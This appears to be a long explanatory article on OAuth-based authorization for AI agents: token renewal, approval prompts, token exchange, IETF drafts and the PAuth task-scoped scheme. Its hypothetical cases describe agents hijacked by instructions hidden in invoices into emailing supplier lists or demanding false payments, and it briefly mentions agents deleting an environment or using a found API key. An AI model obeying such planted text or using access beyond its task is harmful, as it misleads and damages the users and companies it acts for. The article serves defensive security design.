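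During Helen's run, she moves to another team, loses access to a folder and then leaves the company. These changes would normally happen months apart, spread over many runs of a weekly task, but the systems would make the same checks.

| Time | What happens | What the systems check | If renewal continues | If the next renewal fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | Helen approves the connection | Her login and her consent | The run begins | Not applicable |
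| Monday 17:30 | She moves to marketing | The token, her account and her file permissions, all still valid | The agent keeps working on finance files | It stops at 18:00, 21 hours early |
| Monday 21:20 | An administrator removes her from the finance folder | Her current permission for each file | The agent can't open the folder but can still send email | It stops at 22:00, 17 hours early |
| Tuesday 11:10 | She leaves and the company disables her account | Whether the account is active, at the 12:00 renewal | Possible only if nobody has disabled the account; the run then ends at 15:00 | It stops at 12:00, 3 hours early |

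Helen's move to marketing doesn't affect the run, because an ordinary OAuth grant doesn't record her job. If she had been doing the work herself, she would have known to hand the invoices over. Refusing the renewal would stop the agent at 18:00, but the finance team may still want the report.

A scheduled task is easier to hand over. OpenAI lets users share one through a link that contains the instructions and the schedule but none of the owner's credentials or data. Helen's successor could use it to set up a copy that ran with his own accounts and permissions. Somebody would still have to delete the original, and the link would not transfer a run already in progress.

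The agent loses access to the folder sooner, at the same time as Helen, if the file service checks her permissions at every request. Connecting an app gives her no extra rights in the service behind it, as OpenAI's *Troubleshooting apps in ChatGPT* explains. Some services instead read a user's permissions from the token, in which case her old permissions would last until 22:00.

By then the agent has had access to the folder for more than 12 hours. Its notes and the unfinished report still contain the figures, and it can still send email as Helen. At midnight it could write to a supplier about invoices she is no longer allowed to open. The mail service would allow this because her permission to send mail hasn't changed. Cancelling the whole grant would prevent it, but would also stop everything else the agent does for her.

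When Helen leaves, the company disables her account at 11:10. The agent already has a token that is valid until noon, so a service that checks only the token would accept it for another 50 minutes. At noon, the authorization server refuses to renew it. Windows Active Directory's *How Entra handles token lifetimes* describes this delay in Microsoft's identity system, where users could keep reading email for a while after their accounts were disabled.

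The company's decision may not affect accounts it doesn't control. If Helen had her own login at a supplier's website and connected the agent to it, that connection could outlast her job. Security Point Break's *The OAuth Access was Approved. But the AI Agent Chaos was Not* quotes Aaron Parecki, who has worked on OAuth for many years, on why employers miss such connections. When an employee links an agent to a business application, the employer's administrators won't see the link unless the application shows it to them.

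The agent's maker may not know what has happened either. Unified.to notes that Google's error message often doesn't show why a refresh token failed, and recommends asking the user to reconnect. That is sensible when a token has merely expired, but in Helen's case the request might go to a mailbox that nobody reads while the finance team keeps waiting for its report.

### Short tokens and lasting consent

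One way to avoid these renewals is to issue an access token that lasts as long as the job. Microsoft's *Configure token lifetime policies* mentions that an organisation might want longer tokens so that a script can run for more than an hour. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* keeps the limit at one hour because the ministry could not cut off access from a stolen eight-hour token until it expired. It tells the ministry's developers to use refresh tokens instead.

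Suppose a service checks only whether a token is valid, and an employer disables the user's account at a random moment in the token's lifetime. The token will then keep working for, on average, half of that lifetime.

| Access token lifetime | Renewals in a 30-hour run | Average access after the account closes | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 119 | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 29 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
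| 8 hours | 3 | 4 hours | 8 hours |

A service could avoid the delay by checking the token with the authorization server at every request. This adds work to each request, and the service has to refuse everyone if it can't reach the server. Chen and colleagues see this approach as a particular problem between organisations, since a supplier would have to depend on its customer's systems to process an order.

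Shorter-lived tokens make it easier to cut off access, but renewing them doesn't involve the user. The authorization server can confirm 29 times that Helen's account is active and that nobody has revoked the grant, without ever checking whether she still wants the suppliers to get those emails. If renewal required her confirmation, the run would stop on Monday evening and wait for her.

Regular use can also keep an old consent valid indefinitely. Microsoft issues a new refresh token each time an application uses the old one, and Google's six-month limit applies only to unused tokens. A weekly task's token might therefore never expire, so the task can keep running after its owner has forgotten it.

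Other rules end access at times that have little to do with the task. According to Unified.to, a Google refresh token that includes Gmail access can stop working when the user changes their password. This is an exception to Trend Micro's warning that such grants survive a password change, and it is useful after a theft. But if Helen's company used Google, it would also stop a legitimate run when she changed her password on Monday evening for an unrelated reason.

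Employers have limited control over how long a user's login lasts. Microsoft stopped letting organisations set the lifetime of refresh tokens in January 2021, although they can still set it for access tokens. Organisations that want more frequent checks can instead set how often users must sign in. A company could require a new login every day, but the user would then have to sign in at least once during a 30-hour run, possibly in the middle of the night.

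Parecki thinks long-lived consent comes more from convenience than from a flaw in OAuth. Application makers didn't want to keep interrupting their users, so they asked once and, as he put it, "we're just going to remember that thing". The standard supports his view, since it lets the authorization server decide whether to issue a refresh token. Microsoft also chose its two default lifetimes, 24 hours and 90 days, itself.

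Convenience is only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues point out that OAuth has no standard way to link tokens to a task. If a provider wanted Helen's consent to end with the invoice check, it would have to keep its own record of which tokens belonged to that job, and the services the agent used might not recognise that record. So even a provider willing to bother its users would find it hard to ask for their consent one task at a time.

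### Approval by phone

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets an application ask for approval when the user isn't in front of it. It is an OpenID Foundation standard. The ordinary consent screen is no use if the user has closed the browser and gone home. With CIBA, the request goes to the user's phone:

1. The agent needs a permission that it doesn't have, such as permission to send email to suppliers. Its software contacts the authorization server directly and identifies Helen and the access it wants. It can include a short message for her to read.
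2. The authorization server returns a reference number for the request and a time limit.
3. The server sends a notification to Helen's phone. She confirms who she is, for example with a fingerprint, and approves or refuses.
4. Meanwhile, the agent's software checks back with the server or waits for word from it. If Helen has approved, it receives a token.

The agent can do other work while it waits, and Helen doesn't have to return to her desk. A company could also use CIBA to ask her once a day whether a long run should continue, which would replace some of the silent renewals with a decision by her. A request that arrives at 3 a.m. will probably expire before she sees it, and the agent then has to ask again, skip the step or stop.

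Helen also needs to know what she is approving. Alice's assistant asked for approval a day after the conversation that would have explained the request, a problem Chen and colleagues call "context collapse". A phone message such as "Send email as you?" has the same problem. Chen and colleagues recommend that approval for an important or irreversible action cover its exact details, and that the service verify the approval before the action takes effect. Helen might see the list of suppliers and the text of the email before she approves. If the agent then added a supplier, her approval would no longer match the action.

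Otsuka and colleagues argue that CIBA can't scale to the number of requests that autonomous agents make. This is convincing if the agent needs approval for each of several hundred emails, but less so if Helen can approve them as a batch, or if the agent asks only before the two or three steps in a run that would be hard to undo. But somebody has to identify those steps beforehand, and an agent on an open-ended job may come up with one that nobody anticipated.

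### Approval fatigue

People who receive many similar approval requests may start to approve them by habit. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user who keeps a list of software tasks in Notion describes having to confirm every change ChatGPT makes there. The user says they approve these requests every time and asks for a way to allow the same action permanently or for the next 30 minutes.

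This is one person's experience, and someone who approves every request may still be reading them. Even a high approval rate across many users would be hard to interpret. If only one request in 200 is harmful, a careful user will approve 99.5% of them, which is close to the 100% a careless user would approve. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to insert some harmful requests and count how many each user approves.

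Experience with other security decisions suggests that users shouldn't be the main protection. Ashley Rose, chief executive of the security company Living Security, told Security Point Break that employers had relied on users to handle phishing and passwords for two decades, and that it hadn't worked. She expects the same result with permissions. An agent's requests may be harder to judge than a suspicious email, because most of them come from the user's own agent.

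AI companies have responded by letting users choose how often to be asked. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", with intermediate levels for reading and for low-risk changes. The standard account-wide settings don't include "Allow all actions", though it may be available for individual apps. A user who is tired of confirming changes in Notion can allow them without asking there and still require confirmation for email.

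In July 2026, Anthropic documented that routines ran without approval prompts and that the agent could make changes through any connector the user had included. By November, it had switched to a classifier that determines which actions are allowed, as in its browser extension. If the classifier blocks too many actions, the run stops and shows the user a prompt, which stays open until somebody answers. The user has far fewer decisions to make than if they had to approve every action, and those that remain are more likely to deserve attention.

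Waiting for the user delays an unattended run. ChatGPT also pauses a task when an action needs approval. If Helen's agent paused at 1 a.m. and she answered at 8 a.m., the run would finish seven hours later than planned, when she no longer worked for the company.

### Ending access early

An event signal can close the gap between a company disabling an account and the account's last access token expiring. The identity system notifies services that the account is disabled, and they refuse its tokens from then on. Microsoft calls this continuous access evaluation. With such a signal, Helen's agent would lose access to her mailbox shortly after 11:10 instead of at noon.

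This works only if the mail service supports these signals, and Windows Active Directory notes that not every service has enforced revocation immediately. The identity system also has to receive a record of the event. An administrator closes Helen's account in that system, but her move to marketing may appear only in the personnel records. An employer could connect the two systems but would still have to decide whether a change of team should end every job an employee has running, and ending them all would often be wrong.

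*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a more ambitious design. The user's refresh tokens stay in a protected store on a separate server. The agent gets only its own short-lived token, which should last 15 minutes and must never last more than an hour. To read a file, the agent sends that token to the server, which checks the request, uses the stored credential to fetch the file, and returns the result. When the user revokes the agent's token, the server must stop accepting it within one second. If the agent has passed part of its access to other agents, the server must cut them off within five seconds.

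Those times are requirements in a draft, so they don't show that a working system can meet them. They are plausible under this design because every request goes through a server that can refuse it. The agent also never holds a credential that an attacker could trick it into revealing. But the agent can't work when that server is down, and the server stores many users' tokens, much as Context.ai did.

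A competing draft would give agents their own refresh tokens to use while the user is offline. Sweeney says the disagreement is over whether agents should hold long-lived credentials at all. The IETF's OAuth group did not explicitly take up agents acting for users until June 2026, and neither proposal is a standard.

### Stopping a run

Event signals react to a change in the user's account, but Helen might want to cancel only the invoice check while she still works there. Chen and colleagues give the example of Alice telling her assistant to cancel the picnic, which should end every permission and pending action connected with it. The OAuth standard for revocation handles one token at a time and doesn't group tokens by task, so Alice's assistant would have to work out which tokens to cancel.

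The user has to choose among several controls that do different things. For ChatGPT, OpenAI describes these controls in its pages on permissions and the cloud browser, its release notes, and *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*.

| What the user does | What it ends | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Logs out of all listed sessions | Those ChatGPT sessions | Connected apps |
| Sets an app to "Always ask" | Actions in that app without approval | The access already granted by the app's provider |
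| Disconnects an app account | Future access through that account | Other connected accounts |
| Clears one site's data in the cloud browser | The login to that site | Logins to other sites |

In an emergency, many people would try logging out first, but that doesn't disconnect the apps. Disconnecting the mail account would stop Helen's agent from writing to suppliers, but it would also stop every other task that uses her email. Deleting the task is more precise if she can find it.

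Turning off a schedule may not stop a run already under way. CustomGPT.ai warns in *How scheduled tasks works* that switching off the feature prevents future runs but lets the current one continue. In Claude Code, the switch on a task's page pauses its schedule, while each run is a separate session with its own page. Someone who wants to stop an agent mid-run should therefore check the session as well as the schedule.

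When malware infects an employee's laptop, a security team may want to cancel all of that person's tokens at once. Chen and colleagues found no standard command for this, and revoking the tokens one by one could take thousands of requests during an attack. Individual providers offer their own tools. Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016) explains that administrators can revoke an application's access, after which any request with the old token fails. But a company that uses twenty services may have to revoke access separately in each one.

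The company may also need some of its agents to keep running after an employee leaves. The builder of an OpenAI workspace agent, which a team can share, can have it act through each user's account or through its own. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* recommends that the agent's own account be a service account, which isn't tied to a person. In Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for shared channels, scheduled work continues after the person who created it leaves the organisation.

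Any sudden stop can leave work half done. Suppose Helen's agent had written to 40 of 90 suppliers when it lost access at noon on Tuesday. Her successor could restart the job, but unless the first run left a record he can open, the new agent might write to the same 40 suppliers again. For a bank transfer or a database migration, stopping halfway could do more harm than finishing.

Coding agents can limit this problem by submitting their work for review. A scheduled task in Claude Code normally puts its changes on a separate branch and opens a pull request, a proposal for somebody to review and merge. If the task loses access early, it leaves an unfinished proposal and the product keeps working as before. Helen's agent could similarly have saved all 90 emails as drafts in a folder the finance team shares. Her successor could then have read them on Tuesday afternoon and sent them under his own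 name.

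## Tokens that name both the person and the agent

Suppose that at 00:12 on Tuesday, while Helen is asleep, her agent emails a supplier to demand repayment of $40,000 that the supplier doesn't owe. The supplier complains, and the company wants to know who sent the email. If the agent was impersonating Helen, the mail service's log might contain this entry:

```
Tue 00:12  user=helen  action=mail.send  to=supplier-17  result=allowed
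```

If the agent was acting by delegation, the service could also record the agent:

```
Tue 00:12  user=helen  agent=invoice-agent  action=mail.send  to=supplier-17  result=allowed
```

| Investigator's question | Impersonation entry | Delegation entry |
|---|---|---|
| Whose account sent the email? | Helen's | Helen's |
| Did Helen send it herself? | Unknown | No, the invoice agent did |
| What else did the agent do that night? | Unknown, because its actions look like hers | Every action logged under its name |
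| Did Helen approve this email? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Why did the agent ask for $40,000? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Was an attacker controlling the agent? | Unknown | Unknown |

The impersonation entry would look the same whether Helen wrote the email, ran a script, or had her session stolen, as WorkOS's *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026) points out. With the agent's name in the log, Helen no longer has to prove that she was asleep. The company can also find the agent's other emails from that night and warn the suppliers who received them. To answer the last three questions, an investigator needs records that the mail service doesn't have, such as the agent's prompt and the invoices it read. The agent's maker may have them.

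### How a token exchange works

The mail service can log the agent's name only if a source it trusts supplies it. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues describe a standard way to supply the name. They wrote it for servers that call other servers for a user, but it also works for agents. An application sends the authorization server one or more tokens it already has and gets back a new one for a particular purpose.

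For Helen's agent, the exchange would go like this:

1. The agent starts with two tokens. The subject token represents Helen, for whom it is acting. The actor token represents the agent itself.
2. It sends both to the authorization server and asks for an exchange. It can specify the service where it wants to use the new token and the scopes it needs.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Helen. Her token can include a field called `may_act`, which identifies who is allowed to do so.
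4. If the server agrees, it returns a new access token, which the agent presents to the mail service.

The decoded token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "sub": "helen",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "exp": 1796086800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent"
  }
}
```

The `sub` field (for "subject") identifies Helen, and the `act` field (for "actor") identifies the agent. The other fields give the server that issued the token, the service it is for, what it allows and when it expires, in this case 1 a.m. on Tuesday. The authorization server normally signs the token, so the agent can't swap in another name without invalidating the signature.

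RFC 8693 requires a subject token, but the actor token is optional. If the agent sends only Helen's token, the new token can identify only Helen, and the agent impersonates her. Even if the agent sends both, the authorization server decides whether the new token names both. A company can therefore use RFC 8693 throughout its systems and still have only Helen's name in its logs.

An exchange can also reduce access. In one of the standard's examples, a server trades a token for one that works at a single back-end service for one minute. Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse, but they don't require the new token to allow less than the old one. They also make it optional for an authorization server to check the identity of the application requesting the exchange. Without that check, a thief might be able to trade one stolen token for several others.

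The exchange doesn't link the old token to the new one. If an administrator revoked Helen's original token at 00:05, the agent might still be able to send email until 01:00, unless the company had built a way to pass the revocation on. The server doesn't usually issue a refresh token in an exchange, though it can for work that continues while the user is away. Without one, an agent on a 30-hour run with one-hour tokens would have to repeat the exchange every hour and would need a valid token for Helen each time.

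### When one agent hands work to another

Now suppose the invoice agent finds the differences and a second agent writes the emails. The second agent exchanges the token it received from the first, and the authorization server puts one `act` field inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "helen",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, the mail agent, and the inner one identifies the agent that had the work before it. A third agent would add another layer, so an investigator could trace the work back to Helen.

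When the mail service decides whether to allow a request, RFC 8693 lets it consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. The earlier actors in this history are "informational only". Suppose the company doesn't let the invoice agent send email, because that agent reads documents from outsiders. An attacker hides an instruction in an invoice, and the invoice agent asks the mail agent to send the supplier list to an outside address. The mail service receives a request from the mail agent on Helen's behalf and allows it. Anyone who checks the log later can see that the invoice agent was involved, but the list will already have been sent.

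The company has a chance to prevent this at the exchange. When the mail agent presents the token it received, the invoice agent is still the current actor, so the authorization server can refuse the handover. This is harder in a longer chain, because by the next exchange the invoice agent is an earlier actor.

The rule exists because a server issuing a new token may copy the names of earlier actors without independently checking them, as McGuinness (2026) warns in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft submitted to the IETF. If the mail service relied on those names, it would be trusting every system that had handled the request. WorkOS notes that other IETF drafts aim to make these chains of actors verifiable, so that services could enforce rules about them.

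Chains can also prolong access. Suppose each token lasts an hour, the authorization server checks only whether the incoming token is valid, and Helen's company closes her account just after the first agent gets its token. If each agent hands over its work after 59 minutes, a chain of four agents would keep access for almost four hours. A server can avoid this by checking Helen's account at each exchange, or by never issuing a token that outlasts the one it replaces. Checking the account is harder when the next agent belongs to another company, whose server may not know that Helen has left.

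The record also includes a handoff between agents only if a token exchange took place. If the first agent passes its own token to the second, every request the second makes with it appears under the first agent's name.

### Naming the agent at consent

A token exchange begins after the application has a token for the user. In *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) objected that RFC 8693 doesn't explain how to get that first token or how to ask the user to approve a particular agent. Their draft, often called the on-behalf-of draft, adds two items to the ordinary OAuth grant.

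The first item is `requested_actor`, which the application includes when it sends Helen to the consent screen. The screen should show her the application, the agent and the scopes. WorkOS suggests wording such as "This app wants to let the Finance Assistant agent read your email". The second item is the agent's own token, which the application presents when it redeems the code from the consent screen. The authorization server checks that this agent is the one Helen approved, so that one agent can't use consent she gave to another.

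The resulting token identifies Helen, the application and the agent separately. This is useful when one application runs several agents, since Helen might trust its calendar agent but not want its finance agent to read her mail.

In their draft, Senarath and Dissanayaka say the authorization server "MAY" display a consent screen, which in IETF documents means the screen is optional. An agent name like "actor-finance-v1", from their sample token, also wouldn't tell Helen much about what the agent does. Even if the Vercel employee had seen a named agent next to "Allow All", the token would have given the same access. The draft covers only the step from the user to the first agent, and it doesn't explain how the agent gets a token to prove its own identity.

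### Treating the agent as a workload

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how an agent proves its identity. Its six authors, including Aaron Parecki, work at companies such as AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The draft treats an agent as a workload, a running program that has to identify itself to other programs. Large companies already issue identities to workloads such as payment servers, and the draft mostly combines existing standards.

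Each agent gets exactly one identifier and credentials that prove it controls that identifier. The credentials should be short-lived, and software renews them automatically. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agents, partly because the keys often last for years. The language model must never have access to the credentials, so a prompt injection can't make it reveal them. A hijacked model could still cause the surrounding software to use them.

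They also list what an audit log has to contain. For Helen's email, the log would identify her, the agent, the mail service, the action and the decision to allow it. It would also include the time, a number linking related requests, any risk information that affected the decision, and any later loss of access and its cause. An investigator could use the linking number to connect the email to the invoices the agent had opened earlier. But the minimum list doesn't include the agent's prompt or the model's output, so the investigator might still not be able to explain the $40,000.

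Approvals need a reliable record too. If Helen clicks "approve" in the agent's own window, Kasselman and colleagues don't count that as authorisation. After her click, the agent still has to get a grant from the authorization server, for example through back-channel approval on her phone. The company then doesn't have to rely on the agent's report that she agreed.

The draft puts the agent's identifier in the `client_id` field, which traditionally identifies the application. McGuinness argues that this isn't enough in general, because one registered application may run many agents, and a request may pass through several services before it reaches the one that logs it. If an AI product used one `client_id` for everything, Helen's invoice check and a colleague's travel booking would appear under the same agent name. Giving each agent its own identifier separates their work, but doesn't show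 who made the request after a handover. McGuinness proposes a common format for the `act` field, with labels that distinguish AI agents from people and ordinary services.

### Credentials that describe the agent

Before writing the OpenID Foundation whitepaper, South co-wrote a more ambitious proposal, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025). Under this proposal, a user would give each agent a signed delegation credential. A service could use it to confirm that it was dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represented, and what that person had allowed it to do. The credential would extend OAuth and related login standards, so services wouldn't need an entirely new system.

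The agent's credential could also describe the agent's properties and limits. In one of their examples, a doctor uses an agent to suggest diagnoses in a telemedicine portal. The agent logs in with the doctor's ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it all the patient's records, including a video assessment by a specialist. But the agent can process only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard warning, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent's credential had stated this limit, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

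The portal would not have learned from the names in a `sub` and `act` pair that the agent couldn't watch a video. It could learn this only if somebody listed the limitation beforehand and the portal checked for it. Makers know that their agent can't process video, but they are less likely to know which kinds of invoice it misreads.

In another example, a hospital's agent sends a claim to an insurer's agent. If each can verify whom the other represents, a criminal can't easily pose as the hospital. But the insurer can't tell from the credential whether the hospital's agent has made a mistake or followed an instruction hidden in a patient's file.

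South and colleagues also propose separate credentials for a person's work and private life, so that a service can refuse an agent that uses work documents to fill in a personal form. Refusing is fairly easy if the agent tries to open a work file with a personal credential. It is much harder if the agent already has the text in its notes, because the service receiving the form can't determine where the text came from.

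### Where the proposals stand

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft expires after six months unless somebody updates it. A working group that adopts a draft has agreed to develop the idea, though it may still change or abandon it.

| Proposal | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues (RFC 8693) | Tokens that identify the user and the current actor | Published standard since 2020 |
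| Senarath and Dissanayaka | The agent's name at consent | Individual draft, expired in February 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | One identity per agent and a minimum audit log | Adopted by an IETF working group |
| McGuinness | A common format for the `act` field | Individual draft; the April 2026 version was valid until 1 November |
| South and colleagues | A signed credential with the agent's permissions and limits | Research proposal |

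Senarath and Dissanayaka last revised their draft in August 2025, and it expired on 26 February 2026. Two months later, WorkOS still described it as in progress and expected its main ideas to become part of OAuth within a year or two. That may still happen, since other drafts address the same problem. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced furthest. By September 2026, the IETF's workload identity group had adopted it and replaced it with a version under the group's own name. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) already builds on it for platforms that host many agents.

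Several drafts compete or overlap. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence of the user's consent with chains of agents. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) proposed a new kind of OAuth grant for agents but expired in April 2026. A company that builds for one of these drafts now may have to rebuild later.

### The OpenID Foundation and NIST

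In his October 2025 whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, South argued that agents should act under authority delegated by their users instead of impersonating them, because impersonation weakens accountability and security. An agent should have to prove what its user has delegated to it.

He also warned against every vendor inventing its own identity system for agents, because developers would have to connect to each system separately and each would have its own weaknesses. He worried about chains of agents too, because there was no clear way to ensure that permissions shrank as work passed from one agent to the next. Some agents switch between acting for a user and acting on their own, so logs have to show which they were doing at the time.

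In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*). It asked for comments by 2 April, including on how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf, and received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

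The number of responses shows that organisations care about the problem, but NIST has not yet settled on an answer. On its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST offers a summary of the comments and invites more. (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the original paper used "AI".) NIST is still deciding the project's scope and whether a demonstration is the best way to help.

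### What a second name leaves unsolved

Adding the agent's name doesn't reduce what the token allows. If Kiro had used a token that named both itself and the engineer but carried the engineer's full role, it could still have deleted the environment. But AWS can use the name to write a rule for agents, such as requiring a second person to approve any deletion in production, even when the engineer is exempt.

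WorkOS makes the stronger claim that delegation can only reduce an agent's authority. The agent gets only the permissions that it and the user both have and that the service accepts. If Helen can read, edit and delete files, her agent can read and edit them, and the file service lets agents only read, then the agent can only read. This works if the company has set separate limits for the agent and the authorization server applies them. If the company gives the agent all of Helen's permissions, the agent's own limits remove none of them. McGuinness deliberately leaves these decisions to each organisation, so a service can fully support the format and still allow agents far too much access.

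A token that names both the person and the agent also doesn't show whether the agent was hijacked. If the demand for $40,000 came from an instruction hidden in an invoice, the log entry would be the same as if the agent had misread a number. According to Enterprise Security Tech, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners describes a similar problem, in which compromised agents approve payments while looking legitimate in audit logs. The guidance still recommends narrow permissions and a distinct identity for every agent. A distinct identity is useful because once a company knows that an agent is compromised, it can shut off that agent without locking out its user.

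The same is true of a stolen token. If the token stolen from Context.ai had identified its agent, the thief's requests would have appeared under the agent's name. Investigators would have blamed the wrong culprit, but they might have suspected Context.ai sooner than if the log had shown only the employee.

Some services will ignore the agent's name, because a program that doesn't recognise a field in a token usually skips it and processes the rest. The mail service would then accept the token, send the email and log only Helen's name, and no error message would warn the company that the agent's name was missing. McGuinness notes that an authorization server and a service have no standard way to find out whether they both support the field, so organisations have to arrange it between themselves. If a task uses eight services, the agent's name will be missing from the records of any that don't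 support the field.

Browser agents use session cookies instead of these tokens, and a session cookie has no place for an agent's name. A coding agent that uses an API key it found, as the one at PocketOS did, appears in the records under the name attached to that key. So an agent with its own identity can still leave misleading records if it uses a cookie or someone else's key.

Charlie might not have been locked out of his research database if his agent had been identifiable, but this can also hurt users, because a shop that recognises agents can turn them all away. Tokens that carry more names also reveal more about who is working with whom, so Kasselman and colleagues advise putting as little personal information in them as possible.

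### How far adoption has got

The clearest example of adoption is Microsoft Entra Agent ID, part of Microsoft's identity system. WorkOS reports that it is in production and adds token fields identifying the caller as an agent to the receiving service. It extends Microsoft's older On-Behalf-Of flow, a well-known use of token exchange. So delegation by agents is practical when one company controls most of the systems involved. But the fields are Microsoft's own, which is the kind of fragmentation South warned about.

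McGuinness reports that many organisations don't record the agent explicitly and instead infer it from the application's `client_id`. IAMDevBox cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. A server that relies on a fixed key has no OAuth token that could name both the person and the agent. Many of those servers may be hobby projects that few people use, so the shares of actual agent traffic could be quite different.

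Major products still act under the user's name, as scheduled tasks in Claude Code do. If Helen's agent worked this way, the company would have to ask the agent's maker who sent the email to the supplier, and the answer would depend on whether the maker had kept the transcript.

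## Limiting permission to the task the user asked for

A token that named both Helen and her agent would still have let the agent demand $40,000 from a supplier, because `mail.send` covers any email to anyone. Payments have the same problem. If a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the bank can use OAuth to ask only whether the agent may make transfers. Once the user agrees, the agent could use the same token to send $5,000 to a stranger.

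Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, describe this as a gap between operators and operations. An operator is a kind of action, such as a transfer, and an operation is that action with particular values, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob. They argue that agents will have excess permissions by design as long as tokens permit operators.

A narrower scope such as `transfer_up_to_500` helps a little, but it still permits a $499 payment when the user agreed only to $100. To prevent this, the bank would need a separate scope for every combination of amount, recipient and date, and some values don't exist yet when the user gives permission. If she asks the agent to pay a quarter of her credit card balance, nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance. Asking her to confirm every call would soon lead to approval fatigue.

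Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization), a system in which the user approves a task and each service independently determines which calls the task requires. The service allows those calls and asks the user about any others.

### What Rich Authorization Requests already allow

OAuth has had a way to specify values since 2023. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), add a field called `authorization_details`, which an application can use alongside scopes or in place of them. For the transfer to Bob, a simplified version might look like this:

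```json
{
  "type": "payment",
  "amount": "100.00",
  "currency": "USD",
  "recipient": "bob-account-17"
}
```

The authorization server uses these details to ask for the user's consent, and the bank checks the payment against them. One request can contain several such permissions. The user can also fill in what the application left open, such as which of her accounts it may read. The standard also works with back-channel approval, so Helen's phone could show her a recipient and an amount instead of "Send email as you?"

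For a single bill, this solves most of the problem. The bank still has to decide whether the same permission can pay the bill twice, because none of the standard's common fields limits the number of uses. Each service also defines its own types of permission. Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no general way to compare two requests, so an authorization server needs custom rules to tell whether a new request goes beyond an earlier one.

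Sharma and colleagues object that the user can approve only values that are already known. In a task with several steps, the agent would have to come back for approval whenever one step produced a value that the next step needed. A bank could avoid some of these interruptions by defining a permission with a maximum amount, but then the agent could again pay more than the user asked for.

### How PAuth checks a payment

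In one of the paper's own examples, a user asks the agent to check her Citi credit card and, if the balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from her Chase account. PAuth handles the task as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't change it. The agent works out that the task involves Citi and Chase, and both banks receive the signed text along with descriptions of the tools available.
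2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The bank never runs this program. If the model fails to produce a valid one in three attempts, the bank allows nothing without asking the user.
3. Ordinary software at each bank picks out the parts of the program that determine the calls to that bank. The result is a natural-language slice, a precise description of the call the bank expects.
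4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. This matches Citi's slice, so Citi replies with $1,200 in a signed envelope, which holds the value and a record of the call that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is over $1,000, and calculates that a quarter of it is $300. The accounts match too, so Chase makes the payment.

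Chase's slice looks roughly like this:

```
let balance = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", balance / 4)
```

The envelope prevents the agent from inventing the balance. Without it, a hijacked agent could tell Chase that the user owed $40,000 and pay $10,000. In the table below, the first three calls come from the paper and the last two follow from its rules.

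| Call to Chase | Balance signed by Citi | What Chase does |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Citi $300 | $1,200 | Pays |
| Pay Citi $301 | $1,200 | Asks the user, because a quarter of the balance is $300 |
| Pay John $300 | $1,200 | Asks the user, because the payment should go to Citi |
| Pay Citi $225 | $900 | Asks the user, because the balance isn't over $1,000 |
| Pay Citi $300 | Altered by the agent, so the signature is invalid | Drops the call |

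When Sharma and colleagues write that PAuth blocks a call, they usually mean that the service asks the user about it. The question is at least specific. Chase, for example, would ask whether she wants to transfer $301 to Citi, which is much easier to answer than whether the agent may make transfers.

A prompt injection can still mislead the agent, but it can't easily change what Chase expects, because Chase's model never receives the web pages or emails that the agent reads. The model does receive descriptions of the other services' tools, so a hostile service might try to hide instructions in them.

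### Tests on 100 tasks

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark called AuthBench. They took most of its tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office jobs, and added five shopping tasks. For each task, they replayed the correct calls and then tried calls that the task didn't justify, such as a payment to a different recipient, a call to an unrelated tool, or a purchase that skipped a budget check.

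| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Tasks that needed the user | Unjustified calls allowed |
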